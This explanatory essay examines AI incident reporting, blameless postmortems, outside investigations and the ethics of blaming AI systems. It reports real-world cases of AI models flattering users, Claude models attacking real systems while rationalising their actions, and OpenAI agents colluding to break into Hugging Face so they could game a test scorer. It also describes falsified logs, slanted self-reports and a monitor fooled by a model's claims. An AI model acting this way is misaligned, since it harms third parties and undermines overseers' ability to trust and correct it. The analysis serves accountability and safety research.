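AI has nothing like NASA's system. The best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that both take their incidents from news articles, and that outsiders cannot analyse the fuller records that developers keep. Allmendinger and colleagues combined three public databases into a set of 9,001 incidents and found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of them.

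News coverage favours sudden and shocking events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. It adds that one product can generate many entries, so the totals count reports, not separate failures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) suggests treating the counts as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm.

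Reports of near misses are even scarcer than reports of harm, because journalists seldom hear about harm that did not happen. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for recording near misses. They also cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents. A regime that relied only on developers' software to detect failures could miss many that a nurse or customer would notice.

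Publicity does not seem to change what companies tell investors. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risk warnings that the companies had filed with the US financial regulator before and after each one. In half the cases, the company never mentioned that type of risk. Only 1% of incidents led to a revised warning that referred to what had happened. These figures show little about safety, because a company could still have fixed its product without telling investors. They do suggest that companies rarely disclose their failures in these filings.

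### Why AI reports may be harder to use

NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands of others. But only a few companies develop the most powerful AI models, so a description of what a model did may be enough to identify its developer. Removing an engineer's name may not conceal their identity much if only six people worked on the test. A legal ban on retaliation would protect that engineer better than anonymity.

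Secrecy also stops warnings from spreading. A developer that discovers a dangerous failure and tells only its own staff repeats what United did in 1974. Sending a confidential report to a government office changes little unless the office can warn other developers, as NASA does with its alerts.

Developers also replace their models quickly. The investigation of the Washington collision took a year, and a developer might replace the model under investigation more than once in that time. Findings about that model's weights would then be of little use, but findings about how the company tested it, or what it allowed the model to access, could still apply to the next one.

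Even a successful fix to one AI model may not carry over to others. A larger painted X helps every pilot who lands in Los Angeles. But if the triage agent's developer retrains it to account for a heart medicine that hides a warning sign, competitors' agents will keep making the mistake, and the developer's own next model may make it again.

Cases from one agent can still be used to test others. Suppose hospitals collect 400 patients whom the agent ranked dangerously low, remove their names, and give the records to a public authority. Any developer could run its agent on them before each release. Checking whether a change had worked would then be much easier than in aviation, where nobody can repeat an approach with the same crew and weather. Developers might train their agents on the cases, which could teach the agents the answers without correcting the fault. To guard against this, the authority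 could release 300 cases and keep 100 for its own tests.

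## What can a blameless postmortem of an AI failure do?

To correct a fault, a developer has to find out what caused it, and the people who know most may be the ones who made the mistakes. A blameless postmortem encourages them to talk by promising not to punish anyone for what they reveal. Software companies have written such reviews for years, mostly about website outages, and AI companies now publish some about their models.

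### From hospitals and cockpits to software

The British psychologist James Reason, who supplied much of the theory, argued in the 1990s that a serious accident usually needs several failures to coincide. A nurse may give a patient the wrong drug after a manufacturer chose confusing packaging and a manager left the ward short of staff. Sacking the nurse doesn't fix the packaging or the staffing. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker added that people rarely do things that seem foolish to them at the time, so an investigator should ask why the action made sense to the person who took it. In 2001 David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, wrote a guide to "just culture" for American hospital managers.

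In 2012 John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, described how its engineers applied these ideas when the website failed. In *Postmortem Culture*, the engineers who keep Google's services running describe a similar procedure. They decide in advance which events need a postmortem, such as lost data or an outage that users notice, so nobody has to argue about it afterwards.

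If the triage agent's developer followed this procedure, its engineers would write a timeline of when they released this version, what information the agent received about the patient, how it ranked the patient, what the clinician saw, and when someone noticed the mistake. They would then list the contributing causes and agree on changes, assigning each to a named person with a deadline. Senior engineers would check whether the team had saved the data, looked deeply enough for causes and planned adequate changes. Google's engineers say that an unreviewed postmortem "might as well never have existed". Google shares the finished document as widely as is useful.

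People writing a blameless postmortem ask what the test results looked like to the person who approved the release and whether anyone else would have spotted the problem, while a manager looking for someone to discipline asks who approved it.

### Why leave out punishment?

Some of the evidence about an AI failure exists only in people's heads. Suppose an engineer saw an odd test result before the release and decided it was harmless, but no log recorded that thought. If admitting it could cost the engineer their job, they have a reason to keep quiet. The review could then miss a cause, the company could fix the wrong thing, and the failure could happen again. A blameless postmortem removes the engineer's reason to keep quiet by promising not to punish them. Allspaw described how punishment can start a cycle in which engineers tell managers less, managers understand the daily work less well,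 and more errors follow.

Punishment may still make people more careful, so giving it up may lead to more mistakes. Suppose an AI company's engineers make 100 dangerous slips a year without the threat of punishment, and admit to 60. With that threat, they make 90 and admit to 18. If every admission leads to a fix that prevents one slip the following year, the blameless company will have 40 slips in that second year and the punitive company 72. If only one admission in ten leads to such a fix, the blameless company will have 94 and the punitive company about 88. With these figures, giving up punishment reduces slips only if at least about a quarter of admissions lead to fixes that work.

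The argument also depends on fear being what keeps people quiet, but often they have other reasons. The Canadian hospital staff, for example, thought near misses too minor to report. Engineers also have to believe the promise that they won't be blamed. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, describes meetings where somebody reminds everyone that they are blameless, and whether people believe it may depend on who is in the room. Even an employer that promises not to sack anyone can't promise that a prosecutor will never read the document.

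Google's engineers are confident that postmortems have reduced the company's outages, but they don't compare Google with similar companies that don't write postmortems. A company that writes careful postmortems probably takes care in other ways too, which could also reduce outages.

### Where just culture draws the line

Marx distinguishes human error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness. An engineer who mistypes a number has made an error, and Marx would console them. Skipping a slow test because the whole team skips it, and no longer seeing the danger, is at-risk behaviour. Marx would coach that engineer and find out why the team skips the test. An engineer who sees that the agent ranks heart patients too low, understands the danger and releases it anyway is reckless, and Marx would discipline them.

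The line between blameless and blameworthy conduct depends on what people knew and chose, and it should fall in the same place whether or not anyone got hurt. That is hard to manage, because once a patient has suffered a permanent injury, an odd test result looks like an obvious warning.

Reason recommended a substitution test. If someone else with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same position, punishing the individual is unlikely to help. This works well for the mistyped number. But if everyone on the team would have skipped the slow test, the substitution test clears the engineer and leaves open whether a manager should have stopped the habit.

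Dekker doubts that there is a line to find between honest error and recklessness. He thinks it matters more who gets to draw it. A company that judges its own staff can call a director's gamble an honest error while calling a junior engineer's shortcut reckless.

Google's engineers write postmortems on the assumption that everyone involved had good intentions and acted properly on the information they had. This is a sensible assumption at the start of an interview, but it would be a false conclusion if somebody had ignored a clear warning. A company therefore needs a separate procedure for suspected recklessness, with different investigators and a clear rule about what the postmortem team must pass on to them. Aviation's penalty waiver likewise excludes deliberate violations.

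### Three explanations from AI companies

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and endorse their doubtful ideas. The company started withdrawing the update three days later and published a detailed explanation on 2 May. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another training signal that had limited flattery. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

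OpenAI said it would add such tests and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even without numbers to support them. It did not identify who had decided to go ahead despite the testers' doubts, or estimate how many people had acted on bad advice.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, is closer to the traditional kind. Users had complained for weeks that Claude's answers were getting worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the model. One sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's tests had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules had also limited engineers' access to the conversations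 users were complaining about. Anthropic corrected the bugs and promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the live service. It said little about how the wrong answers had affected the people who relied on them.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because someone had misconfigured the tests and the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that reading in its September assessment. It now thought the models had shown biased reasoning, by interpreting the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, by pursuing their tasks despite the possible harm. "Recklessness" here describes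 the models and does not mean that any employee was reckless in Marx's sense.

Anthropic also reported a fourth intrusion, which its first search of about 141,000 records had missed. Staff found it while gathering material for METR, the research group that tests AI models. Preparing for an outside investigation had therefore improved the inquiry before that investigation began. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

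Anthropic added tests that imitate the incidents, strengthened its monitoring and set new conditions for the outside firms that test its models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the security changes separately. The September assessment concentrates on the models' behaviour, so it does little to explain why nobody checked the internet connection. It examined the fourth incident in less depth than the others, and it found no single root cause.

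### What is new about investigating a model

Engineers can often reproduce a conventional program's failure by giving it the same input, but an AI model may respond differently each time. In one of the Anthropic incidents, the model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real. Anthropic then restarted the model from earlier points in the record, and in most runs the model carried on attacking. A timeline of the original run alone would have made the model look more cautious than it was.

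The same problem would affect the triage case. Suppose the agent ranks this patient too low in 3% of attempts. Engineers who rerun the case ten times have about a 74% chance of seeing no mistake, and might then conclude that the hospital had entered the notes wrongly. They would need about 100 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

Reruns can also test a proposed cause by repeating an incident many times with one detail changed, which accident investigators can't do with a human pilot. Anthropic reran its most serious incident from a record edited to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was on the real internet. The model admitted more often that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable. This counts against the July explanation that a mistaken belief caused the attack.

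Investigators can usually learn something by asking a pilot what happened, but a model's account may be less reliable. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. The answers to follow-up questions were inconsistent, and Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more readily when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. An employee who fears punishment might behave the same way, though nobody has shown that the cause is similar. A blameless postmortem promises not to punish the people involved, and there is no reason to expect that promise to make a model's account more reliable.

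The cause may also lie in training. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning and couldn't find it. The behaviour appeared during training but did not become more common as training went on. Adding more exercises in good behaviour reduced it, so the company may have a way to fix the problem without knowing what caused it. That is useful, but it gives other developers little idea of what to avoid.

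To find an incident's root causes, METR says outside investigators would need to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Ideally, they could also remove part of the data, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

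### Who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion?

OpenAI allowed much less after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the work of three people, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data.

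The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier episodes during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the arrangement. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. It stated that the report notes anything OpenAI removed that was important to its conclusions.

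Even on these terms, the investigators learned that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks. The investigators concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the test answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. News reports had often described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers.

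On the first visit, the investigators had a selection of about 285 records. By the third, they had about 1,300 and discovered that a term they had taken for a project's name was the name of an agent. A report written after two days would have contained that mistake and probably others.

Some of the evidence was unreliable, because about 7% of the records contained entries that agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught it describing a deceptive act too charitably, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them elsewhere. They could not rerun the main model either, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident, even for its own researchers. This was a reasonable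 precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevented the kind of experiments from which Anthropic learned the most.

OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that outside advisers would assist the company's review and its own Safety and Security Committee would oversee it. OpenAI admitted that in late May one of its teams had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but that the leaders handling a related security problem in July had not known about the communication or understood what it meant. It also said that it had not run its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning on these tests, and that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Axios led with the missed signals in *OpenAI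 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### How independent was it?

Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained to OpenAI's chief executive that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute for releasing the records. He asked how often the company's models had reached the internet without permission, and whether someone had disconnected monitoring during earlier tests. Arnold and Llerena object that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams reports that they want a federal body like the NTSB that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify.

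In OpenAI's defence, Platformer points out that no law required the company to publish so much. METR praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions openly and sharing unredacted records. The investigators stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. An investigator with the power to compel evidence would not depend on such invitations.

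The limits on scope seem more serious than the right to redact. The report is good evidence of what the agents did over about two weeks, but almost no evidence of whether OpenAI took reasonable care, because the investigators had agreed not to assess the safeguards. Readers therefore can't use it to decide whether anyone was to blame, though it may leave them with the impression that independent experts considered the question and found no one at fault.

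METR's later agreement with Anthropic, which covers the four Claude intrusions, is considerably better. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, includes records from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would also get access similar to an employee's to assess risks more generally.

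Giving investigators more access does not guarantee that the public will see more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was not an incident investigation, omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to disclose the removal and state its main conclusions, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

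### Does a blameless review protect the company?

A rule that protects engineers can easily end up protecting their employer too. The company's name is on the product and its directors set the budget for testing, but it can use a document that finds no one at fault to defend itself in court. A blameless postmortem doesn't have to protect the company, because the promise is only that individuals won't be disciplined. A regulator can still fine the company, and a patient can still sue it. The triage agent's developer could withhold an engineer's name and still publish the warning that the engineer received.

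Lawsuits give companies a reason to write less candid postmortems. American law deals with a similar problem in aviation by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages while allowing its factual reports. Lawmakers could similarly protect what an engineer tells a postmortem team but leave the logs and test results available to a patient's lawyer. If they protected the whole file, a company could hide evidence by putting it in a postmortem.

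In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the writer Dan Davies describes a related problem, the "accountability sink". This is an arrangement that hands a decision to a rule or process, leaving people harmed by the decision unable to reach anyone who can change it. A passenger who loses a seat on an overbooked flight can complain to the gate staff, but they didn't write the policy, and whoever did will probably never hear the complaint.

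A postmortem can become such a sink if its writers say that "the process" allowed a release when a particular executive approved it. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security investigation after its agents' activity caused an outage, and two days later it allowed the tests to restart. METR's account attributes the approval to "OpenAI" rather than to a person. According to Fortune (2026), commentators asked why the company had not stopped the tests after discovering that the agents were communicating. Answering that would require knowing who approved the restart, what they had been told and what the downsides of a longer pause would have been. The decision may have been reasonable, since OpenAI says the people handling the July problem did not have all the information.

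Google's engineers write that you can't fix people but can fix systems. This is good advice for dealing with a tired engineer's mistake, but it is less helpful for executives' decisions, because executives design the system. A postmortem should therefore record important decisions by the decision-maker's role, along with the options that person turned down, even if it names no junior staff. OpenAI has promised clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, which should make the next such decision easier to trace.

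### Who chooses what to publish?

A company can publish the postmortems that make it look thorough and withhold the rest. A May 2026 METR report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, and few of them have a public postmortem. Companies can also leave out particular facts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not released the exact instructions it gave the agents, which would have helped outsiders judge how much they contributed to the attack.

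Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some information, such as security weaknesses and users' private conversations. A regulator could still set a minimum for what they must disclose after a serious incident: the timeline, the warnings received, the safeguards that were off, the causes considered and rejected, and the changes promised. The EU's code of practice requires the final report to analyse root causes, but the report goes to the AI Office, so it is of little use to an injured patient.

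Victims also have no place in the usual procedure. Hugging Face had engineers and records of the attack, so it could publish its own technical account in July, which Forlini found more detailed than OpenAI's. The triage patient has no engineers or records, but may know things the developer does not, such as when the pain got worse and what the receptionist said about it. Dekker's later work on just culture starts with who was hurt, what they need and whose job it is to provide it.

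Engineers might speak less freely with the patient in the room. The hospital could instead collect the patient's questions before the review and answer each one in person afterwards, even if the answer is that nobody knows. It should not ask the patient to agree that the review was blameless.

### Fixes that nobody makes

The ACM Queue article describes a familiar sequence in which a group meets for an hour, spends the last ten minutes listing improvements, and then gets distracted by a new product or another outage. In one survey, 91% of respondents considered recording such improvements the core purpose of these meetings, but many companies have no reliable way to make sure they are carried out.

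The article's author also spent three months observing 12 engineers at a company that used postmortems differently, mainly to correct the engineers' understanding of how the company worked. In one review, they learned that a customer support team in another state had been handling many security problems without knowing how to reach the security engineers. Introducing the two teams was probably more useful than adding another item to a list.

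Teams at that company could also skip a fix if they judged that a few short outages would cost less. This is sensible when the company bears the cost of its own outages. If the triage agent's developer made the same calculation, patients would suffer much of the harm, so the developer should not decide alone.

Someone outside the company therefore has to check the promised changes, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded those changes. Companies can do some of this checking themselves by testing a fix on the original failure. Anthropic ran its new monitors on the records of its incidents, and one type missed the worst incident because it accepted the model's written claim that nothing was real. Six months after its postmortem, the triage agent's developer could publish a list of the changes it had made and those it had dropped, with reasons. The hospital could then run the injured patient's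 notes through the new version a few hundred times and count how often it still ranked the patient too low.

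## Does it make sense to blame the AI system?

Even if the hospital's new tests show that the triage agent has improved, the injured patient may still be angry with it. When every person involved took proper care, the agent may seem the only thing left to blame. Many philosophers consider blaming an AI system a mistake, but some argue that such blame can do good. In experiments, people readily blame machines.

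### The retribution gap

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, predicts that robots will leave people wanting retribution, meaning punishment that a wrongdoer deserves, when nobody deserves it. He worries less about compensation, which strict liability or a public fund could provide. His argument has six steps:

1. When an agent causes serious harm, people want to blame and punish that agent or someone responsible for it.
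2. As robots do more, they will cause more harm.
3. People will therefore want to punish robots, or the companies and programmers behind them.
4. Often, neither the robots nor their makers will deserve punishment.
5. If people want to punish someone and nobody deserves it, there is a retribution gap.
6. The spread of robots will therefore create a retribution gap.

As evidence of a desire to punish, Danaher cites experiments in which people gave up something of their own to punish rule-breakers. Even people who say they favour deterrence tend to choose punishments based on what the offender deserves. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, consider the evidence more mixed because other psychologists explain punishment by its social benefits.

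Danaher doubts that robots have the mental states that culpability requires. Like Matthias, he thinks the makers of a learning machine will rarely be culpable for what it does, and he would not punish them for ordinary negligence.

A believer in retribution could reply that there is no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this, but he worries that frustrated people may punish scapegoats or lose respect for courts that never find a culprit. He also sees an opportunity for reformers who want punishment to reduce harm rather than give people what they deserve.

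Perhaps people could satisfy their desire for retribution by punishing the machine, as when a hotel owner in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers* thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher cites studies in which people blamed robots more if the robots looked human, and less if they explained what they were doing. He warns that a company could exploit this by designing a robot to attract the blame that the company deserves.

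Another option is to hold executives responsible for their robots as military commanders are for their troops. Danaher's cautionary example is Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the Allies executed for his soldiers' war crimes, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

### Does wanting to punish someone justify it?

Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, replies that the desire for retribution is not evidence that retribution is right. He borrows an evolutionary argument from the philosopher Isaac Wiegman. Anger makes punishment seem right whatever its results, but anger probably evolved because punishment had useful results, such as deterrence. People would therefore have this feeling even if punishment had no value in itself, so the feeling cannot show that punishment has such value.

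After the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. The vans belonged to Waymo, which had nothing to do with her death. Kraaijeveld admits that nobody can be sure of the attackers' motives, but he thinks the case shows how a desire for retribution can lead to scapegoating.

He wants people to take responsibility for such impulses, much as they might for an unconscious racial bias. They could rehearse a plan: if a robot harms someone and I cannot identify anyone to blame, I will think that retribution is not the appropriate response.

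This case doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because attacking Waymo's vans over Uber's crash is wrong on any theory of punishment, including a retributive one. The plan is also harder to follow than it sounds, because the triage patient cannot know whether anyone is to blame until someone has investigated, and by then the patient may have been angry for a year.

Kraaijeveld is still right that a desire to punish does not mean that anyone is to blame. If frustrated people might turn on scapegoats, that is a reason to investigate properly and explain the findings, but not to give those people someone to punish.

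### What could blaming a machine achieve?

In *The point of blaming AI systems*, Altehenger and Menges separate the question of whether an AI system can deserve blame from whether blaming it does any good. They consider systems that act on goals and something like beliefs. They examine six functions of blame and conclude that blaming such systems can serve five of them. This gives people some reason to blame AI, though other reasons may outweigh it.

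They reject one function of blame, retribution. They see nothing good in making a guilty party suffer for its own sake, and they doubt that blame can harm an AI system. Today's systems probably feel no pain, and there is little reason to think they have desires that a rebuke would frustrate.

Blame can also change an AI system's behaviour. A supervisor could review people's complaints and reprogram the system, or the system could learn from the complaints directly. Altehenger and Menges add that a well-designed machine would not respond to blame by making excuses or accusing someone else, as people often do.

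An AI system could learn from blame, but it may learn to avoid complaints without avoiding harm. Users' ratings similarly helped teach GPT-4o to flatter them. If the patient shouts at the triage agent, that will probably make no difference to the next patient unless the developer hears about it and changes the software.

Blame can start a moral conversation, in which the person who did wrong explains or justifies their actions, or apologises. In a paper accepted in April 2023, Altehenger and Menges said that systems like ChatGPT could not explain how they reached their decisions, and that it was unclear whether they could ask for forgiveness. By 2026 AI models could write out their reasoning, answer questions about it and apologise. But their explanations may be wrong, and Claude models gave Anthropic inconsistent answers about their break-ins. A patient could now have this conversation with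 an agent, but would have little reason to trust what the agent said.

Altehenger and Menges have a second argument, which does not depend on what machines can say. People still discuss the wrongs of American slaveholders, who can no longer explain themselves, because the discussion helps the living think and act better, and people could discuss a machine's conduct for the same reason. The comparison is imperfect, because the slaveholders deserved blame when they were alive. People can discuss what a machine did, and whether anyone should have built it differently, without blaming the machine.

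Blame can also be a protest, which puts on record that the victim did not deserve what happened. Suppose a self-driving car prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety. Pedestrians who condemn the car stand up for themselves even though it cannot understand them, just as people do when they protest against dictators who will never hear about the protest.

Signalling works in a similar way. If you tell a colleague that his racist joke was unacceptable, the person he mocked learns that you are on their side, and everyone else in the room learns what you stand for. Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. Diners who objected to it would send the same signals.

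Protest and signalling can both work for onlookers, but the machines in these examples have objectionable priorities that somebody chose or failed to correct. The triage agent only made a mistake, which shows no contempt for the patient. The patient can still protest that nobody should have to wait hours for urgent treatment, and the hospital's staff can agree, without blaming the software.

Victims often want a wrongdoer to recognise the wrong, and the agent cannot do this either. It can produce the words, but nobody has good grounds to think it understands what the injury means to the patient. Other people can recognise the wrong, and the patient may value that recognition more coming from them.

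The last function is managing relationships. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that blaming someone means recognising that they have damaged a relationship and changing one's attitude towards them. Altehenger and Menges imagine an AI system replacing the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. The system is supposed to prioritise the staff plan, but starts neglecting it to search for bargains online. The household stops relying on the system and orders a new one, much as the authorities might withdraw a ferry company's licence after an accident.

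This is a sensible response, but people also stop relying on a leaky kettle without blaming it. Altehenger and Menges would point out that a kettle makes no decisions. Even so, a hospital can stop using an unreliable triage agent without thinking that the agent has wronged anyone.

### Does blaming the machine protect the company?

Blaming a nurse who did nothing wrong is unfair, even if it comforts the patient. Altehenger and Menges argue that this objection largely does not apply to an AI system, because blame does not hurt it. If they are right, a patient who curses the triage agent is not being unfair to it.

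The greater danger is that people will direct their anger at the machine instead of a company that deserves it. Altehenger and Menges accept that this danger may sometimes outweigh the reasons for blaming the machine. In other cases, nobody else is to blame, so blaming the machine doesn't let a culprit escape blame. And sometimes a victim needs support immediately, when the real culprit is not available. Someone who sees the robot waiter ignore a customer might reasonably object without first finding out who programmed it.

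These replies work better for a bystander than for an institution. The triage patient will probably blame the agent long before anyone knows whether the developer was careful. A hospital spokesperson who says "the AI made a mistake" may be telling the truth, but may also lead people to stop asking who approved its use.

Companies have already tried to shift blame onto their software. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes how Air Canada tried to distance itself from what its chatbot had told a customer. The ruling held the airline equally responsible for the accuracy of its chatbot and its website.

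The patient should be free to be angry with the agent, but the hospital and the developer should not encourage that anger. They should describe the agent's mistake together with the human decisions that allowed it to affect the patient.

### Do people want to punish machines?

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay on military robots, suggests that punishing a robot might satisfy people. It cites a 2012 experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game. Every player found more than the required seven objects, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Many became visibly annoyed and argued with it. Afterwards, 65% held the robot accountable to some degree, while none said the same of a vending machine. Researchers were secretly controlling Robovie, though 71% of the players thought it was acting by itself. The players' reactions don't show that punishing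 a robot would make people feel justice had been done.

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked about punishment directly. They gave 3,315 Americans a story in which an AI program, a robot or a person caused harm in medicine or war. Participants rated how responsible the agent was, how much to punish it, and how aware it was of what it was doing. These are the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 3:

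| | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Participants wanted to punish machines that they considered barely aware of their actions. They also doubted that punishment would deter the machine (−0.75 on a scale from −2 to 2) or achieve retribution (−0.89). They opposed letting machines own assets, without which a machine could not pay a fine. A smaller survey of 244 people, chosen to resemble the population, produced similar results.

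Participants thought that a machine could learn from its mistakes, so Lima and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted to punish it in order to reform it. But those who believed most strongly in reform were no keener on punishment than the others, which counts against this explanation. Many participants would not have punished the machine at all, a disagreement that the averages hide.

Participants also held the manufacturer and other people connected with the machine responsible, and wanted to punish them. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that people can blame a machine without excusing everyone else. Lima and colleagues did not test whether punishing the manufacturer would have reduced the desire to punish the machine.

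Ungless and colleagues describe another experiment, in which participants gave up some of their own money to reduce the share of a computer that had divided a fund unfairly. The participants later recognised that money means nothing to a computer. The desire to punish may therefore be partly an impulse that people do not endorse on reflection.

Kneer and Christen looked for differences between countries by analysing answers from 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany to a story based on Sparrow's example of a war crime. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot bombs soldiers who are surrendering. About half the participants read about a human pilot, and the others read about an AI pilot that was "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

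Participants thought the bombing was equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but on average still rated its responsibility above the midpoint of the seven-point scale. In Japan, its rating was not clearly different from the midpoint. Participants also held the general more responsible for sending an AI pilot than for sending a human, so the average responsibility they assigned to the pilot and the general together hardly changed.

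People seem to have moved some of the responsibility from the machine to the nearest human rather than accepting that there was less responsibility overall. Kneer and Christen take this as support for Danaher, but they asked about responsibility, not punishment. Their story also describes a deliberate atrocity, and people may be more forgiving when a machine makes an unintended mistake in a busy hospital.

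### Who escapes blame when a machine is involved?

People may be less angry about the same wrong when a machine commits it. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues described a technology company that hired almost no women because women received lower ratings in screening. Some participants read that a human resources specialist had screened the applications, and others that an algorithm had. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73 for the human and 61 for the algorithm.

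The difference was not statistically significant in the first 240 participants, so the researchers increased the sample to 804. Adding participants after seeing a result makes a false positive more likely. But the researchers announced the change before collecting the extra data, and five further studies, covering race and age as well as sex, found the same pattern. In one of them, a survey of 1,503 people in Britain, the difference was fairly small.

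Bigman and colleagues attribute the weaker outrage to the belief that an algorithm is less prejudiced than a person. In a separate experiment, participants were also less likely to find the company legally liable when an algorithm, rather than a person, had discriminated. This is worrying because the rejected women lose the same jobs either way, and software can reject far more of them.

The explanation is less certain than the pattern. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies, with 1,252 participants in total, in which people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Small differences in how researchers describe the software may affect people's answers a good deal.

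Experiments on shared control lend some support to Elish's worry that human operators become moral crumple zones. Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine.

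The results changed when the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in. In the first study, 786 participants rated human drivers about 17 points higher than machines on a 100-point scale of blame and causal responsibility. The machine side's score, which combined ratings of the car and its manufacturer, was 68 when both drivers were machines. It fell to 57 when a human was the backup and to 53 when a human was the main driver, even though the machine had made the same mistake.

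A second study found a gap of similar size, but in three later studies the gap ranged from about 3 to 11 points. It was smallest in the largest study, which had 2,000 participants. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, concludes that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to absolve carmakers. He suggests that governments may need to regulate the safety of these cars directly.

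The clinician in the hospital case is like a backup driver, so people may blame the clinician more and the developer less. An inquiry would need to explain what the clinician could see and how long they had to act on it.

### Would people still want a culprit after a fair inquiry?

These experiments suggest that people still look for a culprit when a machine causes harm. They blame the machine somewhat less than they would blame a person, and they often also blame the people around it. But most participants judged invented stories, and in many of them somebody had clearly done something wrong. The researchers did not test what people would want after a credible investigator had found that everyone took proper care.

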